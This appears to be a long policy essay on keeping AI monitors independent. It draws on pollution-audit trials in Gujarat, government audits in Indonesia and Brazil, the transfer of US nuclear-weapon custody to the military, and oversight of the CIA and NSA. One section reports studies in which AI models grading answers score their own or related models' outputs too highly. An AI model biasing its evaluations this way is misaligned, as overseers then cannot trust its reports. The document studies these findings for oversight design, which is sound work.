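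About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For organic waste in water that received no further treatment, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

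Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants with small violations had little reason to spend money on cleaning up, even when auditors reported them accurately. This matches Feaver's model of civilian control, in which better detection does little where punishment is unlikely.

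### Why the parts cannot be separated

The trial does not show the separate effect of who pays the auditor. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurement together, and a year later added the accuracy bonus for every auditor under the new rules. Testing each part separately would have needed many more plants.

They also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no checks could keep the money and invent the readings. If plants continued to choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business, even with some risk of a check. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. In terms of the collusion condition, repeat measurement and the bonus both raised the reward for telling the truth.

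The evidence for a separate effect of the bonus is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this jump to the bonus, but their interpretation assumes that nothing else changed at the same time for only one group.

AI developers choose and often pay the outside evaluators who test their models, so the Gujarat audit market is a reasonable comparison. But a law that only moved the evaluators' pay to a public fund would copy just one part of the treatment. The trial supports a package in which someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, the fee covers the full cost of the work, and a second team repeats some of the tests.

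Gujarat adopted much of this package in 2015. The International Growth Centre's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution* lists random assignment of auditors, an end to bargaining over fees, and random checks by independent technical staff. J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software makes the assignments. Neither the auditors nor the regulators choose who audits a particular plant, which also gives some protection against officials who might prefer a compliant auditor. It is less certain that the gains will last, because the trial covered two years and Duflo and colleagues warned that the people doing the repeat measurements could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

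### How often to inspect, and where

The same researchers ran another trial in Gujarat at about the same time, this one on the board's own inspectors. It covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The board had been inspecting some plants less often than its rules required, so the researchers raised inspections to the required minimum at a random set of plants.

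Duflo and colleagues found that plants assigned extra visits were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution limits. But the board found no more extreme polluters than before, and average emissions did not fall significantly.

This was partly because the inspectors already had a fair idea of where to look. When they chose which plants to visit, half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model to estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. An earlier version of the paper (Duflo and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as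 much as an ordinary one, because the added visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters. The board still had poor information, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues concluded in 2018 that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random choice helped in the audit trial because it prevented plants from shopping for a lenient auditor. It did much less in the inspection trial, where choosing plants at random meant ignoring what inspectors already knew about who was polluting. An AI monitor would probably do best if developers could not choose their evaluators and the monitor could decide which models to examine closely. But a minister could then press the monitor to spare a favoured company. Choosing a small share of examinations at random would make this harder and might find problems that nobody had suspected.

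### Outside auditors in Indonesia and Brazil

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He measured missing money as the gap between what each village said it had spent and what independent engineers estimated the road should have cost. In villages where the government announced that it would certainly audit the project, instead of the usual 4% chance, the missing share of spending fell by eight percentage points.

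Olken also tried involving more villagers in monitoring the projects, which had little effect on average. It did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers notice when they aren't paid, while few villagers can tell how much material went into a road. It worked only where villagers did not leave the monitoring to one another and local elites had not taken over the process. The public would have similar trouble monitoring models that developers use only internally.

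Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) studied 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, so the lottery picked some places more than once. Their paper, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. The 8% is a proportion of existing corruption, so it can't be compared directly with Olken's eight percentage points.

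The lottery decided which municipalities the government audited, so it did not compare different kinds of auditor. The auditors were, however, well separated from the municipalities they audited. Ferrali and Kim write in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* that the government recruits auditors on merit and sends them to a municipality for only two weeks, partly to prevent capture. Earlier studies had found no evidence that the auditors manipulated their reports.

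Ferrali and Kim also studied how local bureaucrats changed after an audit. In the short run, they found improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This surprised them, because the same audits were effective at removing corrupt politicians from office. Exposure may work better on people who face voters than on permanent staff. Most employees of an AI company don't face voters either, so a public report might have little effect on them unless it also threatened sales, contracts or a planned release.

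### Why AI is harder to audit

The auditors in these studies knew what to look for. Pollution has units and a legal limit, and two competent people can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, which made it possible to pay auditors for accuracy. AI tests rarely give such firm results. Two teams could still run an agreed set of tests on the same saved version of a model, and a regulator could reward them for matching results. But if it rewarded only that, evaluators would have a reason to stick to the standard tests and not look for anything unexpected.

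The audited organisations were also weak compared with the state. The Gujarat plants each had less than about $2 million in capital investment, and in the year before the trial the board had ordered water or electricity disconnected at about 10% of those that later submitted audits. An AI developer whose models the government uses would be much harder to cut off. Even in Gujarat, about 30% of the plants in each year of the trial submitted no audit, though the law allowed the board to close them for it. The new rules made the submitted reports more honest but made little difference to how many plants submitted them, so a monitor also needs the authority to make sure it receives reports.

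An AI evaluator who is new to a developer's systems would probably need more than two weeks, the length of a Brazilian audit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors must first learn a lot about a client, each assignment should last longer than a year. An AI regulator could assign evaluators for two or three years and forbid the developer to dismiss them. This would keep much of the separation between auditors and the firms they audited in the Gujarat trial.

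None of these studies compared civilian with military or intelligence inspectors, or randomised who monitors an AI developer. Their results support separating monitors from the companies they watch, but provide very little evidence about protecting monitors from the government. In Gujarat the board had asked for help getting accurate reports, and a trial with a regulator that did not want them might have ended differently.

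### AI models that grade their own work

The closest experiments on AI concern models used as graders. Researchers and developers increasingly use one model to score another's answers, since human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers call it self-preference when a model scores its own answers higher than they deserve. This resembles the problem in Gujarat, except that the inspector and the inspected may be the same system.

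Measuring the bias is difficult because a model's own answers might be better than the others. *Who Judges Matters* and similar studies try to separate favouritism from quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank other models give the same answer. Every model tested ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements.

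The size of the bias varies. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models graded the feedback that smaller models of the same family gave on stories. Compared with the other graders, two favoured their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a third was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. All of them favoured their own output, some strongly and others slightly.

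In the medical study, hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The AI graders seemed to favor the kind of answer they would have written, whether or not the model was named. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, had a financial reason to be lenient. Changing who pays would not correct this bias in an AI grader, so the remedy is to use a different grader.

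A grader can't favour its own answer when it grades a different model, but it may still favour a close relative's. In the image study, Qwen models favoured the other model's output in nine of the twelve pairings between different Qwen models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites research in which graders favoured models that function similarly to themselves, so a grader from another company may not be fully independent either.

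Using several graders can reduce the influence of any one of them. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety risks, combined the scores of three models and found no strong sign that they favoured models from their own families. Of the three used alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the least stable results and agreed least with human reviewers. A regulator that replaced a developer's own grader with a single outside model could therefore remove this favouritism but get worse grades.

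## Civilian custody of American nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1967

Historical cases lasted longer than the field experiments and involved stronger opponents. One of the best documented is the dispute over who should hold American nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress gave custody of the weapons to a civilian agency. The armed forces wanted custody themselves and gained it over the next two decades.

### What Congress gave the civilians

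The Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In the autumn of 1945 Congress began to consider who should run the work in peacetime. The May-Johnson bill proposed a part-time board and allowed serving officers to sit on it and to fill the two senior full-time posts. Opponents called this military control and feared that a military programme would rush into an arms race, bypass democratic debate and make life unpleasant for scientists. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) considers the label "military control" not entirely accurate.

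Congress rejected that proposal and passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time civilian commissioners and a civilian general manager, to develop, make and store all atomic weapons. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), traces what happened next. The government later released it with many of the numbers blacked out.

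The Act left the military some influence. A Military Liaison Committee advised the AEC on anything with a military use, and the director of the AEC's Division of Military Application had to be a serving officer. More importantly, the president could "from time to time" direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defence required. Congress kept this clause when it replaced the Act in 1954. Presidents relied on it for the transfers that followed, so the armed forces had to persuade only the president and never needed a vote in Congress. They could also ask again after every election, because no president could bind the next (a mild form of the commitment problem).

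At first the AEC had very few weapons to hold. In April 1947 its chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that the country had about 13 bombs. None were assembled, and no team was competent to assemble them.

### The request of July 1948

The military wanted custody anyway. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces had to hold the bombs to be ready to use them at all times. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, objected that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. The following May, the committee listed the duties of custody, which did not include deciding when to use a bomb. The custodian would account for, guard, inspect and repair the weapons, and make them available for training and scientific study.

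In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. Within a week Truman ordered B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July, at a White House meeting with Lilienthal and the other commissioners, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal formally asked Truman to transfer the bombs to the armed forces.

A note dated the next day, *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), records two main arguments for the transfer: that whoever had to deliver the bomb should have custody of it and so become familiar with it, and that a single command should control everything needed to fight. Forrestal made the case at greater length in a memorandum summarised in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). He warned that an enemy attack could cause confusion and delay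 if one agency held the bombs and another had to assemble and drop them. He also argued that crews needed to know a weapon's defects and how to alter it in an emergency, and that the military could store the bombs closer to where it would need them. He admitted, though, that the armed forces would need four months to prepare.

Lilienthal replied that the atomic bomb was not simply another weapon, because using it would have enormous diplomatic consequences. He also argued that the 1946 Act dealt with the president's constitutional powers, and that the AEC could inspect and improve the bombs more efficiently if it kept them. Truman said that he meant to keep responsibility for using the bomb. Six days earlier he had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

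Truman refused the request two days after the meeting. His stated reasons were public policy, the link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the world situation. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman had privately mentioned the coming election and said they could look at the question again afterwards. But the election can't have been his only reason, because in April 1949, five months after winning it, Truman told the AEC's scientific advisers that the matter would stay decided for as long as it was up to him.

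The two sides were partly answering different questions. Forrestal asked who should store and maintain the bombs, and he assured Truman that the military did not intend to take over the decision to use them. Truman and Lilienthal were mostly worried about that decision. In 1948 civilian custody settled both questions, because the Air Force could not use bombs it did not hold. If presidents later found another way to control the use of the weapons, Truman's main reason for civilian custody would disappear.

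### How the exceptions grew

Soldiers were doing most of the custodial work before the military took custody of any bombs. According to the Defense Department's history, a storage site code-named Baker had eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel. The soldiers inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons under AEC supervision, an arrangement that began in June 1949 and soon applied at every storage site. The AEC had too few staff to do this work alone and had no plan to hire more. In March 1951 Gordon Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, remarked that AEC custody was an empty concept because the military already did so much.

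The early bombs were easy to hand over in parts because each had a large non-nuclear assembly and a small nuclear capsule, which a crew inserted before use. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 of the assemblies for training. After the Korean War broke out later that month, he let them store more assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. By the end of July, 89 assemblies were in Britain. The AEC kept the capsules in the United States and planned to fly them out in an emergency.

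The first complete weapons followed in April 1951. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked Truman for them directly. Dean heard about the request and called the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time he saw him. Truman assigned nine bombs to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, personally, and the Air Force took them to Guam in June.

In September 1952 Truman approved a general formula that gave the Defense Department custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as were needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". The AEC would keep the rest. The formula set no limit on the number needed for readiness, and the armed forces' estimates of their needs could be very large. Later in the decade, General James Gavin told a congressional committee that the Army alone needed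 151,000 nuclear weapons, when the whole country had fewer than 6,000.

In June 1953 President Eisenhower went further and approved the transfer of a nuclear capsule for every assembly already stored on Guam and on carriers. The earlier exception had become the argument for this one, because the assemblies were of no use unless capsules were readily available, according to a 1961 summary of an AEC paper. (The summary is attached to Belk's *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, written for President Kennedy's national security adviser.) In December 1954 Eisenhower also agreed to spread weapons across air and naval bases inside the United States and to transfer custody of them.

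The AEC objected to losing the most powerful weapons, and in August 1955 Eisenhower let it keep custody of any with a yield above 600 kilotons, even at military bases. At first, civilian custodians lived on the bases and travelled with the capsules. The Joint Chiefs complained that this caused delays, and Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson added that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal what it was carrying. In June 1956 the AEC agreed that military officers could act as its custodians on ships, aircraft and trucks, and from February 1957 officers did so at every base. The AEC's custody of these weapons was then mainly nominal, and Eisenhower ended it in February 1959.

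In April 1956, he had approved an emergency plan for everything still in AEC storage. If one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the AEC's custodians had to hand over every finished weapon without waiting for the president's specific approval. A 1960 revision required an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority.

Wainstein and colleagues give the number of weapons each side held at the end of each fiscal year, not counting assemblies without capsules.

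| Year | Held by the AEC | Held by the military | AEC share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 100% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 98% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 99% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 90% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 66% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 61% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 46% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 32% |

By the time Eisenhower left office in January 1961, the stockpile had grown to about 18,000 weapons, and the AEC held roughly a tenth of them. The Defense Department's history dates the final stage of the transfer of custody to the military to 1966 and 1967. Under later administrations, new warheads went to the military automatically.

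The AEC gave up the principle of civilian custody well before it lost the weapons. In mid-1953, nine months after the formula that entitled the military to whatever it needed, the AEC still had 99% of the stockpile, so civilian custody would have seemed secure to anyone who judged it by the number of bombs. The AEC's holdings more than tripled between 1953 and 1959, but its share fell sharply because three-quarters of the growth in the stockpile went to the military.

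### Why the AEC lost the weapons

Wellerstein found that civilian custody ended through many small decisions rather than a single one, and he suggests three connected causes. One is the growing Soviet threat. In 1948 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and by 1953 it had a stockpile and the means to deliver it, which made speed much more important. The AEC estimated in 1953 that a presidential order to release the weapons would reach a storage site in twelve minutes, but the Defense Department thought this assumed ideal conditions. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays.

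Wainstein and colleagues point out that the military's case for custody in 1953 was nearly the same as Forrestal's in 1948. The threat had changed much more than the argument, which is good evidence that the threat mattered. But the threat does not explain why there was no limit on the exceptions. A president could have accepted the need for speed and still limited the share of the stockpile that the military could hold.

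Wellerstein also thinks later commissioners fought less hard. Lilienthal believed the first years of a new agency would determine its later powers, so he conceded very little. He left in February 1950, and the next month the AEC itself proposed giving the military custody of the non-nuclear parts. In December 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, recommended that the AEC keep custody of the weapons at military bases, but the Commission sided with the Secretary of Defense. According to the summary that Belk forwarded, the AEC made no concerted effort to defend civilian control after the spring of 1956.

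It is hard to know how much of this was due to character. Even Lilienthal admitted in June 1948 that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons sent to overseas bases, but he never had to act on this because Truman kept the bombs at home. Dean and Strauss faced a war in Korea and a stockpile that was doubling every year or two, and Lilienthal might have given way too in their position.

Wellerstein's third cause is weapon design. Later models had sealed pits, with the nuclear material permanently inside, so there was no capsule for civilians to hold separately. Missiles also had to be ready to fire within minutes. These changes made separate custody less practical, but they came too late to explain its early decline. All American bombs still had removable capsules when Truman approved the 1952 formula and when Eisenhower released the first capsules to match the assemblies overseas.

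Wellerstein adds that engineers could have designed weapons to preserve civilian custody if the government had considered it important enough. The arrangements with American allies support his claim. From the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and American law required it to keep custody of them. For some sealed-pit weapons, an American custodian therefore kept the arming plug, a small part without which the warhead could not detonate. In principle, a civilian could have kept the same plug at an American base. This would have caused a delay, and for some missiles the Defense Department considered even the delay with allies unacceptable. But the government looked for a removable part to restrict allies after it had stopped looking for one to restrict its own armed forces.

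The staffing at Site Baker suggests another cause, which Wellerstein does not list separately. Bradbury's technical objection had been one of the AEC's better arguments in 1948, but by relying on soldiers to maintain the bombs, the AEC trained about 1,500 people who proved him wrong. The AEC also had little part in military planning, so it was poorly placed to question how many weapons were needed for readiness. Lilienthal thought the numbers the military requested in 1949 were arbitrary, but he had no plans of his own to counter them with.

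A single case cannot show how much each cause contributed. The Soviet threat probably made some transfer unavoidable, since bombs stored in New Mexico were of little use to a squadron in England with minutes of warning. How far the transfer went depended more on choices that the AEC and two presidents could have made differently, above all the decision to let the military judge its own needs.

### What stayed in civilian hands

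Presidential control over the use of nuclear weapons, Truman's main concern, survived the transfer of custody to the military. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he reserved the decision to use atomic bombs for himself. Before that, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, he had mostly allowed existing military plans to go ahead. The National Security Council put the rule in writing in September 1948, and the 1952 formula repeated it in the same document that gave the military custody. No statute specified who could order the weapons' use, but presidents kept that power and still have it.

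The president's power to withhold atomic bombs limited the armed forces. Throughout the early 1950s, military planners worried that they would build a strategy around the bombs and then find that the president would not release them, and this worry remained even when the armed forces held the weapons.

But presidential authority is a weaker barrier when the military already has the bombs. While the AEC held them, an officer who misunderstood or ignored his orders could not use one. Afterwards, the main barrier was the military's obedience to orders. Eisenhower also loosened the rule by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain situations, beginning with the air defence of the United States in 1956. The decision was still legally the president's, but he had made it before knowing the circumstances.

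Later presidents narrowed these advance permissions and looked for technical ways to prevent unauthorised use. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting weapons with electronic locks, called permissive action links, which keep a crew from arming the weapon without a code from higher up. The locks restored part of what civilian custody had provided, and they did not slow the move of weapons to distant bases. But they did not replace the AEC, because they gave no civilian agency advance notice that the military was going to ask for many more warheads, or a chance to object.

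Civilians also kept the job of designing and making the weapons. The AEC's successor in this work is the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy. It is responsible for design, production and dismantling, while the Defense Department has custody of a weapon for most of its life. Wellerstein notes that the AEC had become little more than a producer for the military. Producing the weapons still gave the AEC expert knowledge of them, and under the 1952 formula it could examine those in military custody for any purpose it thought necessary.

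### How far the case applies to AI

In 1948 the AEC had some control over the use of nuclear weapons because it physically held them. An AI monitor would hold only the means of monitoring, while the developer kept the model, so any power to stop a dangerous use would have to come from the law. By the end of the 1950s the AEC was closer to that position, because it had the right to examine most of the weapons but no longer controlled them.

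A dispute in 1960 shows that such a position may be worth little. The armed forces wanted to use real weapons from the war reserve in their exercises. The AEC told Eisenhower, who had the power to act, that it feared an accidental nuclear explosion, and it recommended training dummies. The Joint Chiefs replied that the safety features were adequate and that only real weapons would keep crews ready. Eisenhower approved the military's proposal in November, with a reporting procedure that gave the AEC more information.

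Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was more like an AI monitor than the AEC was. It held no weapons, but it could question the people who did. In February 1960 it examined a plan to keep American nuclear weapons on allied fighter aircraft that were ready for take-off. The Defense Department said that the United States kept custody of a weapon even after the aircraft left the ground. The acting chairman, Chet Holifield, would accept this while the aircraft was parked with an American guard beside it, but not "after the wheels are up". Senator Clinton Anderson thought that merely loading the weapon gave the ally a share of custody. The committee could challenge the department's definition because it knew the details of the plan and did not depend on the armed forces for its position.

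Bombs also differ from information in that only one agency can hold a given bomb, so every weapon the military gained was one that the AEC lost or never received. Two agencies can test the same AI model and keep copies of the same logs. A civilian office might therefore keep all its access but lose its importance if officials began to rely on another agency's results, and a table of holdings would not show the change.

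The nuclear case is useful for judging whether a civilian AI office can hold its position against an agency such as the NSA. If the office borrowed most of its testers from that agency, it would be about as independent as the eleven AEC employees at Site Baker. If a president let the agency take over the testing of any model it considered important for national security, the agency could keep widening that exception on its own judgement, as the armed forces did with the exception for readiness. The case is of little use for judging capture by companies, because the AEC's rival was another part of the same government.

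## Civilian and military control of intelligence agencies in democracies

In 1947, a year after giving a civilian commission control of the atomic bomb, Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) as a civilian service. In 1952 President Truman placed the National Security Agency (NSA) inside the Defense Department. Both agencies went on to spy on American citizens, so comparing them offers a rough test of how much civilian status protects against such abuse.

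### Why the CIA was civilian and the NSA was not

The case for a central intelligence agency came from the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The Army and the Navy each held pieces of the warning, and nobody had the job of putting them together. William Donovan, who ran the wartime spying and sabotage service, proposed a permanent successor that would answer to the president. The armed services, the State Department and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) all wanted to keep their own intelligence work. When newspapers obtained the plan in February 1945, critics compared the proposed agency to the Gestapo.

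The National Security Act of 1947 put the CIA under the National Security Council, outside every department, and let the departments keep their own intelligence staffs. To prevent a secret police, it denied the CIA police and subpoena powers and any role in internal security. Although the CIA was a civilian institution, the Act allowed a serving officer to be its director, and an admiral and then a general ran it until Allen Dulles became its first civilian director in 1953.

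The NSA's work was communications intelligence, which means intercepting and decoding foreign messages. The armed services had done this for decades and often competed over it. According to a history published by GovInfo, in the late 1930s they mainly disputed who should cover foreign diplomatic messages. By 1952 the Army, the Navy and the Air Force each had a codebreaking organisation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff controlled a fourth, the Armed Forces Security Agency.

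Truman's government asked George Brownell, a New York lawyer, to address this problem. The other members of his committee represented the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). In June 1952 the committee reported that the four organisations were duplicating one another's work and that the board meant to coordinate them lacked the authority to stop it (Station HYPO, 2025). It recommended a much stronger central agency whose director would report directly to the Secretary of Defense, and a new board, chaired by the head of the CIA, to oversee the whole field.

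Truman accepted most of this in October. His memorandum, reproduced in EFF's *Communications Intelligence Activities*, called communications intelligence "a national responsibility". O'Reilly's *The Brownell Committee and the Establishment of NSA, 4 November 1952* says the order also gave civilian agencies a wider role in the work. The Joint Chiefs lost control of communications intelligence, which remained under the Defense Department.

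The NSA was left under the military for mostly practical reasons. Soldiers, sailors and airmen ran the listening posts, and commanders in Korea needed the results quickly. A civilian agency would have had to build its own network or borrow the military's. Secrecy was another reason. General Ralph Canine, who led the Armed Forces Security Agency and then the NSA, argued in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Armed Forces Security Agency* that communications intelligence had to stay separate from other intelligence work, or its sources would be in serious danger. Truman's order was secret, so Congress never debated whether the NSA should be civilian, as it had with the CIA.

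### What the Church Committee found

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home. The Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate all the intelligence agencies. The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) identified the critical question as how to preserve people's liberties while the government protected their security.

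Investigators found abuses in civilian and military agencies alike. According to a later summary in *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), the CIA gathered information on more than 300,000 people while monitoring groups opposed to the Vietnam War, and Army intelligence did the same to more than 100,000 opponents of the war, including members of Congress. The FBI, a civilian agency, opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, including 65,000 in 1972 alone, according to an extract from the committee's report reprinted by Alpha History. The CIA also opened nearly a quarter of a million letters.

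The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) has a chapter on the NSA, which had intercepted Americans' international messages and passed them to other agencies. For thirty years, three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its military predecessors copies of international telegrams without a warrant.

Civilian status had not protected anyone. The 1947 Act barred the CIA from internal security work, but the agency did it anyway. One reason is that the civilian and military agencies took orders from the same president. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon both politicised the agencies by encouraging them to investigate opponents of the Vietnam War, and a civilian director was no more able than a general to refuse.

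The committee blamed the lack of outside checks. According to Clarke and colleagues, it found that officials had failed to supervise the agencies, and that the agencies had hidden improper activities from their superiors and from Congress. The senators also recalled a warning from Robert Jackson, a former attorney general, that the people who are supposed to supervise such an agency are likely to fear it because it may hold damaging information about them.

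In 1976 President Ford banned the CIA from using electronic or physical surveillance to collect information on Americans' domestic activities, and his attorney general, Edward Levi, restricted FBI investigations of political groups. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee that year, and the House did so in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required agencies to get a warrant from a special court before using electronic surveillance inside the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The government had to show probable cause that the target was an agent of a foreign power, a term that included terrorist groups. The Chief Justice chose the judges from the federal courts, so the agencies had no say in who reviewed them. Congress needed a separate court because ordinary ones lacked the clearances and secure facilities to handle classified cases.

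### Whether outside review did the work

There is some direct evidence that outside review restrains intelligence agencies. The telegram programme ended in May 1975, while the committee was asking about it. The Army had cut back its domestic spying a few years earlier, after a former captain, Christopher Pyle, exposed it in a magazine and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. Control of the agency stayed the same in both cases. But the Vietnam War was also ending, so presidents had fewer protesters to worry about, and the reforms came too close together to measure the effect of each.

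After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect communications and telephone records without seeking approval from the surveillance court. In 2006 the court approved the bulk collection of telephone records under section 215 of the Patriot Act. Its judges heard only from the government, and their orders were secret. The congressional committees knew about the programme but could not discuss it in public. It stayed secret until June 2013, when journalists published documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had given them.

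Outside review did more than civilian status to control intelligence agencies, but it worked best when reviewers could publish their findings or hear from someone who disagreed with the agency. A congressional committee that received secret briefings from an AI monitor would likewise be less effective if it could not tell anyone else what it had learned.

### What the 2013 review group wanted to change

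After Snowden's disclosures, President Obama appointed five people to review American surveillance. They were Richard Clarke, a former counterterrorism official; Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA; and three law professors, Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. Their December 2013 report made 46 recommendations, several about who should control the NSA.

Clarke and colleagues argued for a Senate-confirmed and possibly civilian director partly because the NSA's work had moved closer to civilian life. During the Cold War, the NSA mostly listened to separate Soviet networks. By 2013 its targets used the same phones, software and cables as everyone else, so its decisions affected ordinary users and American companies. Clarke and colleagues thought a country starting afresh would be unlikely to design the NSA as it then existed.

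They also wanted someone else to lead Cyber Command. They argued that military doctrine does not put the intelligence staff in charge of combat, and that the two jobs had become too distinct for one commander.

Another proposal was to split the Information Assurance Directorate, which protected government communications, from the NSA and make it a separate agency within the Defense Department. The NSA's spies use flaws in software, while the directorate's job was to get them fixed. When both worked for the same director, the spies might resist a repair that would end their own access. Senior managers also tended to pay more attention to spying because it produced new intelligence, while successful defence had little visible result. An agency that tests AI models for hacking skill, as the NSA does under Executive Order 14409, could face the same conflict if it wanted to use that skill itself.

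Obama's government rejected a separate head for Cyber Command before it had received the final report from the President's Review Group. Its spokeswoman, Caitlin Hayden, said that a joint post was "the most effective approach to accomplishing both agencies' missions", SecurityWeek reported. In 2014 Congress required Senate confirmation of the NSA director, but no president has appointed a civilian to the post. The group had also proposed separating the NSA's defensive directorate from its spying side, but in 2016 the NSA merged the two, as the blog emptywheel pointed out in *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016).

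By September 2016, senior officials in the same administration had come to support splitting the joint post, according to *Top administration officials support move to separate NSA and U.S. Cyber Command* (Grischkan, 2016). But Cyber Command had developed on the NSA's campus, with the NSA's staff and equipment, so it could not easily meet Congress's condition for a split. The shared leadership began in 2010 as a temporary measure, according to MeriTalk. It has lasted sixteen years, partly because sharing the NSA's resources gave Cyber Command less reason to build its own.

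General Joshua Rudd still led both the NSA and Cyber Command in September 2026. At his confirmation hearing he had called the arrangement "a very effective construct", though he promised to keep it under review. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that Rudd was reorganizing the NSA around China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence to get its intelligence to battlefields faster. It was unclear how this would change the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

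Senate confirmation has proved a limited safeguard because the president can dismiss officials without the Senate's approval. Reuters reported that President Trump dismissed General Haugh and his deputy after an Oval Office meeting with Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who said she had given Trump a list of officials she considered disloyal.

### Moving the telephone records

The review group's proposal for telephone records is the clearest case of a government moving custody of information from one holder to another. The records showed which number had called which, and when, but not what anyone said. The group thought that storing them at the NSA put privacy and public trust at risk. It recommended that the telephone companies or a private third party hold them instead, and that the government be able to search them with a court order. Congress chose the companies as the holders when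 it passed the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

| | Until early 2014 | From late 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the full records | The NSA, for five years | The telephone companies, for as long as they normally kept them |
| Who approved a starting number | NSA officials | The surveillance court, except in emergencies |
| Reach of a search | Three steps from the starting number | Two steps |
| What the NSA received | Bulk records every day, before any search | Records within two steps of an approved number |

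Under the old system, an analyst needed a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that a phone number was linked to a terrorist group before searching from it. The search then found every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, two steps would reach about 10,000 numbers and three steps about a million.

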